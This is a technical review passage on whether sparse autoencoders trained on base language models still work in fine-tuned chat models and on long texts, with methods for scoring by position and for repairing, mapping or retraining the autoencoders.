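No published test appears to measure, position by position, how well an SAE works in a fine-tuned model on texts longer than the SAE's training context. He et al. came closest. They tested long documents in the base model and chat histories in the instruction-tuned model. Some of the chat histories may have exceeded the training context of 1,024 tokens, but the results are averages over all positions.

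Newer work measures other things:

- McDougall and colleagues scored the fidelity of their Gemma 3 SAEs on sequences of only 1,024 tokens.
- Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, applied SAEs to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. They judged them by the concepts that the latents identified. All their SAEs were native to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B.
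- *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* compared the decoder directions most active in short and long answers. On a two-dimensional map they formed separate clusters, and the cluster for long answers was more spread out. If this holds in the full space, an SAE trained on short texts may lack latents that long answers need.

Der and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn and encoding the average once. Their ordinary SAE left 16% of the squared length unreconstructed for single-token activations, but 36% for the averages. An SAE needs to be trained on averages to reconstruct them well.

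Testing the model change and the text length separately is not enough, because two shifts that are harmless alone can do damage together. In the simplified calculation for the Gemma failure, a shift of size 11.3 switched on one extra latent. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by 11.3 and a late position shifts it by another 11.3 in a perpendicular direction, the combined shift is about 16, which switches on about 77 latents. If both shifts point the same way, the total is 22.6 and about 750 latents switch on.

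### Scoring by position

A test that covers both changes runs the same SAE in its source model and its target model, on the same long texts.

1. Find the SAE's training context, and choose texts at least as long as the transcripts it will be used on.
2. Cut every text to the same length. If some are shorter, only the longer documents contribute to the late positions, and the type of text changes along with the position. Do not join short documents to reach the length, since the model may treat each one as a new start.
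3. Run both models with and without the splice, keeping the real activation at the first token because of its extreme norm. Record the clean loss, loss added, L0 and squared error at every token.
4. Average over blocks of positions and plot each measure against position for both models. Use narrow blocks around the training length, where a break would appear.
5. If there is a native SAE with the same training context, add it to the plot. A native SAE trained on longer texts would combine the advantage of the right model with that of the right length.

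The loss added is noisy, so it has to be averaged over blocks of positions. If its standard deviation across tokens is about 0.4 nats, its average at a single position over 166 documents has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is as large as many transfer gaps. Averaging over a block of 128 positions would lower this to about 0.003 nats if the tokens were independent, but the real figure is higher because neighboring tokens are correlated.

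The table shows invented values of the loss added, in nats, for an SAE with a training context of 1,024 tokens. It gives two possible outcomes for the chat model.

| Positions | Base model | Chat model, outcome A | Chat model, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,025–4,096 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 4,097–8,192 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

In outcome A, fine-tuning adds 0.02 nats at every length, and the rest of the increase comes from length. Someone who compared the chat model's 0.22 on long transcripts with a published 0.10 for the base model on short texts would wrongly attribute the whole increase to fine-tuning. In outcome B, the SAE fails only when the model and the length both change. A test on 1,024-token texts gives 0.12 in both outcomes, so it can't distinguish them.

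The loss added by the SAE can rise at late positions because the SAE reconstructs those activations poorly or because errors at earlier positions spread through attention. Splicing the SAE in only from position 4,097 onward, with the real activations left in place before it, separates the two causes. If the loss added in the last block stays high, the SAE is failing on the late activations. If it falls sharply, most of the added loss came from errors at earlier positions.

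## Adapting an autoencoder that transfers poorly

Someone whose base SAE does badly in a fine-tuned model has four options. Roughly from least to most compute, they can reuse it anyway, train it a little further on the target model's activations, learn a map between the two models and use it to transfer the SAE, or train a new SAE.

### Which result points to which option

Reusing a transferred SAE is reasonable when it adds about as much loss as a native SAE at equal L0, with every token included. Reuse can also work if most of the extra loss disappears when the splice skips the first token and newlines, since the user can keep the model's real activations there. If only one layer fails, as the deepest layer did in *DLM-Scope*, only that layer needs a new SAE.

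| Test result | Option | Training tokens in published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added close to native at equal L0, all tokens included | Reuse | none |
| Extra loss disappears when the splice skips a few tokens | Reuse, but skip those tokens | none |
| Large errors on outliers or chat text, good reconstruction elsewhere | Fine-tune the SAE on the target model | 2.5 to 5 million |
| Variance explained close to native, but loss added clearly higher | Fine-tune the SAE on KL divergence as well | 15 to 25 million |
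| Models of different widths, or activations that differ on most tokens | Fit a map, then continue training | 200 million for the map, up to billions for the SAE |
| SAE still far behind native after fine-tuning | Train a new SAE | about 40 million to 16 billion |

These pairings are a judgment based on separate experiments, because no published study appears to have tried all the options on the same pair of models.

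Several rows require a native SAE for comparison, which the user hoped to avoid training. A short fine-tune of the base SAE can partly replace it. If a few million tokens of extra training barely lower the added loss, the base SAE was probably close to what a native one would achieve. If the added loss falls a lot, the user should give the SAE the same extra training in its source model, because some of the gain may come from longer training rather than a better fit to the target.

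A comparison like Chopra's needs the same SAE for every model, so fine-tuning it on each one would defeat the purpose. A single SAE trained on pooled activations, like Du and colleagues', is a better choice for such a comparison than separately adapted copies.

### Fine-tuning the SAE on the target model

The 2024 transfer tests also included further training of the base SAEs on the chat models' activations. This training used 5 million tokens for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 800 million for its native SAE, and 2.5 million for the Qwen1.5 chat model. The table shows the results on the Pile, with outlier activations included.

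| Target model | SAE | L0 | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | native | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.4% | 1,054 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | fine-tuned base | 86 | 0.11 | 98.75% | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | native | 28 | 0.43 | 95.73% | 76.2% | 198 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | fine-tuned base | 28 | 0.39 | 96.06% | 74.2% | 215 |

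Before this training, the Mistral base SAE added 0.14 nats of loss. Measured by loss recovered, which gives more precise figures, fine-tuning closed about 60% of the gap to the native SAE. The remaining gap is slightly smaller than it looks, because the fine-tuned SAE has 15 fewer active latents per token than the native one.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the outliers. With outliers skipped, the original base SAE added only about 0.10 nats to the loss, so a user who cared only about the loss could have skipped those tokens without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did produce an SAE that works at every position, has 86 active latents instead of 126, and explains more of the variance than the original did on ordinary tokens (65.4% against 60.9%).

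The Qwen results are less straightforward. The fine-tuned SAE adds slightly less loss than the native one at the same L0. But fine-tuning seems to have increased the loss added on ordinary tokens, since the original base SAE added only 0.24 nats with outliers skipped. This happened even though variance explained rose from 59.2% to 74.2%. We would expect this if the base SAE had been making the chat model behave more like its base model, and training on chat activations reduced that effect. The fine-tuned SAE would then be more faithful to the chat model despite the higher loss.

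The researchers kept the learning rate and sparsity penalty from the original training. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of the run and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. Fine-tuning used 5 million tokens, 160 times fewer than the full run, but they also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256 activations, so it still made about 19,500 weight updates, compared with 195,000 in the full run. This was their first attempt for Mistral, and they suspected that better settings would improve the result.

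They did not check whether the latents were still interpretable after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to, so a label written for the base SAE may no longer apply. Users could compare each latent's encoder and decoder directions before and after fine-tuning, keep the labels of latents whose directions barely changed, and relabel the rest.

The training and test text both came from the Pile, without chat formatting, so the results don't show how well the fine-tuned SAEs handle conversations. The researchers did not fine-tune an SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B, the model where transfer failed completely. Fine-tuning may help less there, because an SAE that starts so far from a good solution may have little advantage over random weights.

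McDougall and colleagues have since used the same approach for the Gemma 3 chat models. *Resa* (2025) also used it, further training a finished SAE on a reasoning model's activations before using the SAE to guide the fine-tuning of a model.

### Repairs that target the loss

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen added a short final stage that trains the SAE on the model's predictions as well as on squared error. For the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens, he minimized

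½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL )

The factor α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recomputed for every batch, which makes the two terms equal in size. Without this scaling, the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times larger than the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer.

This stage reduced the added loss by 20% to 50%. Training on both terms from the beginning gave similar results, but it requires extra passes through the language model at every step and takes about four times the compute of ordinary training. For very sparse SAEs, with 20 active latents, the short stage did worse than training on both terms throughout.

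Karvonen also tried simpler repairs. A small linear layer or a small network placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the improvement, and a rank-2 change to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half. Adding the layer or network to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further improvement. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct.

Fine-tuning lowered loss but did not consistently improve the latents. On SAEBench, ReLU SAEs got better at finding concepts with a few latents and at changing one fact about an entity without affecting others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on some tests and getting worse on others.

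In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and changed the language model instead. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes Wx + ABx. They trained only A and B, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to those of the original model without the SAE.

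Adapting the language model with 15 million tokens of training closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for Gemma Scope SAEs, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. However, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. The method also helped when several SAEs were active at once, reducing the total loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven spliced into Llama-3.1-8B.

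#### Why a repaired score is not evidence of transfer

Both methods were developed on SAEs running in the models they were trained on, and they improve those SAEs' scores too. A low loss after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the original SAE transferred well.

Low-rank adaptation can reduce the loss added by splicing in an SAE without improving the SAE itself. When it changes only the layers after the splice, the SAE receives the same activations as before and produces the same latents, L0 and reconstruction, so variance explained doesn't change. The loss added can still fall by half, but the improvement comes entirely from the later layers adapting to the SAE's errors. A latent that fired on the wrong tokens still does, and the user is now studying a slightly different model from the one they started with.

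Fine-tuning changes the SAE, so the new score doesn't describe the original one. On Mistral's replies, the transferred SAE added 0.33 nats of loss and the native one added 0.30. Suppose Karvonen's method cuts the transferred SAE's figure by 40%, to 0.20. The transferred SAE would then seem a third better than the native one. But if the same method lowers the native SAE's figure to 0.18, the transferred SAE still adds about 10% more loss, as it did before fine-tuning.

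We should report the score before any repair to measure transfer, and give the transferred SAE and a native one the same repair when comparing them. If a rank-2 change or a constant offset closes the gap with the native SAE, fine-tuning probably shifted the activations in a simple way. If the gap closes only after hundreds of millions of training tokens, the base SAE provided little more than a starting point.

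### Carrying an SAE through a map

Fine-tuning an SAE works best when its directions are already roughly right for the target model. Models trained separately may use different directions, and if their residual streams have different dimensions, the SAE can't run in the other model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) handle this by first learning a mapping between the two residual streams.

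Call the smaller model A and the larger one B. The method uses two affine maps, each consisting of a matrix and a constant vector:

- down, from B to A: x ↦ P↓x + b↓
- up, from A to B: x ↦ P↑x + b↑

They ran both models on the same texts and trained each map to predict one model's activations from the other's. They also penalized the maps for failing to undo each other.

To use A's SAE on an activation from B, we map the activation down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, they can be absorbed into the SAE's own weights:

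W_enc′ = W_enc P↓

b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec

b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

The result is an ordinary SAE for B with the same number of latents, and each latent keeps its index. The first two lines come from substituting P↓x + b↓ into the encoder, and the last two come from applying the up map to the decoder's output.

Without further training, these SAEs performed poorly. The table compares each SAE in its own model with the mapped version in the larger model.

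| Models | FVU, own model | FVU, after mapping | Loss added, own model | Loss added, after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Even in Gemma, the best case, the mapped SAE cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half. The paper's partial explanation is that the reconstruction can vary along only as many directions as the smaller model has dimensions. For GPT-2, that is 768 of the larger model's 1,024.

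However, another of the paper's tests suggests that this limit causes only part of the damage. Mapping B's activations down and back up without an SAE has the same limit, but it raised the loss by only 0.15 nats for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma. Most of the added loss must therefore come from running the SAE on mapped activations, which probably differ from the ones it was trained on, much as a chat model's activations differ from its base model's.

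The mapped SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the mapped weights reached about 90% variance explained with 30% to 50% less compute than one that started from random weights. That figure includes the compute for the map, which was about 1% of that needed for a full SAE training run. The decoder directions also moved less during training than from a random start, so some of the smaller model's latents had carried over.

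The saving has conditions:

- It assumes that an SAE for the smaller model already exists. Training one for Pythia-70M took about two-thirds as much compute as a full run for Pythia-160M, which is more than the saving.
- The estimate counts only the training of the map and the SAE and leaves out the cost of producing the activations.
- With small dictionaries, the map can cost more than it saves.
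- Latents that never fired in the original SAE tend to remain inactive in the new one.

The paper tested pairs of models of different sizes from the same family, but not a base model and its chat version. A base–chat pair has residual streams with the same number of dimensions, so the limit on directions would not apply. A map might therefore help with a pair like the first Gemma 2B and its chat version, as a rotation did for the separately trained copies of a small transformer.

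The map would need training on chat-formatted text, though. Chen, Merullo and colleagues trained their maps on ordinary web pages, without special tokens. When they used the maps to transfer steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behavior) between two Gemma chat models, the results were weak for formatting instructions. They suspect this is because they computed the vectors at the end of the chat template, whose tokens were absent from the maps' training data.

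### Training a new SAE for a chat model

Training from scratch takes the most compute, but it doesn't always require billions of tokens. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained two TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents each on a reasoning model, using 108 million tokens of answers that included the model's reasoning and 65 million tokens of answers without it.

The choice and preparation of the text can matter as much as the amount. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues argue that the usual method, block training, does not suit chat models. Block training joins documents end to end and cuts them into pieces of equal length, so a conversation may share a piece with unrelated text. The model can then attend to that text, which changes the conversation's activations.

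Their alternative, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), has three steps:

1. Put each conversation into the model's own chat template, including its special tokens.
2. Run the model on one conversation at a time, so that no token can read from another conversation.
3. Collect the activations in a buffer, shuffle them, train the SAE on half, and refill the buffer with new ones.

The paper compares FAST with block training on the Pile and with block training on the conversations FAST used. All the SAEs were native to the chat model and trained on about 41 million tokens. The paper reports squared error as a base-2 logarithm, which the table converts to ordinary squared error per vector entry for layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

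| SAE type | Training text | Error, all tokens | Error, special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Pile, in blocks | 4.01 | 36.7 |
| ReLU | conversations, in blocks | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| ReLU | conversations, one at a time (FAST) | 2.62 | 1.57 |
| JumpReLU | Pile, in blocks | 0.0104 | 0.0625 |
| JumpReLU | conversations, in blocks | 0.0087 | 0.0037 |
| JumpReLU | conversations, one at a time (FAST) | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |

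For the ReLU SAE, most of the improvement comes from the choice of text. Switching from the Pile to conversations reduces the error on special tokens by a factor of 13, and processing each conversation separately nearly halves it again. For the JumpReLU SAE, separate processing matters more, reducing the error over all tokens by a factor of five.

These comparisons use the same sparsity penalty for each method, but L0 may still differ. The JumpReLU SAEs' errors are hundreds of times smaller than those of the ReLU SAEs at the same layer. A better activation function is unlikely to produce a difference that large, so the JumpReLU SAEs probably have far more active latents. This could also help explain the paper's tiny KL values.

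The effect on the loss was sometimes large. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, splicing in a block-trained SAE raised the loss by 41% to 46%, while the matching FAST SAE lowered it by 0.15%. At that layer, the JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST had about half the error of the one trained on conversations in blocks when measured over all tokens, and about 1/330 of the error on special tokens. If the loss figures are for the JumpReLU SAEs, as the KL figures are, errors on a few special tokens probably caused most of the damage, as errors on outliers did in the 2024 tests of base SAEs.

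FAST did not always produce the SAE with the lowest error. In layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one FAST SAE had more than 20 times the error of the block-trained ones. In the later layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ReLU SAEs trained on conversations in blocks had lower error over all tokens than FAST SAEs.

Text length does not explain FAST's advantage. Block training used pieces of 2,048 tokens, while FAST allowed up to 8,192. Limiting FAST to 2,048 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely changed its results, and its KL was still about a third of the KL for block training on conversations.

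FAST also produced more interpretable latents, though most were still unclear. GPT-4o rated latents from 1 to 5 on how consistent their strongest activations were. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% scored 4 or 5 with FAST, compared with 10.2% with conversations in blocks and 7.0% with the Pile.

The paper did not test a transferred SAE. But the native SAEs in the 2024 tests were also trained on the Pile without chat formatting, so they were probably weak references, especially at template tokens.
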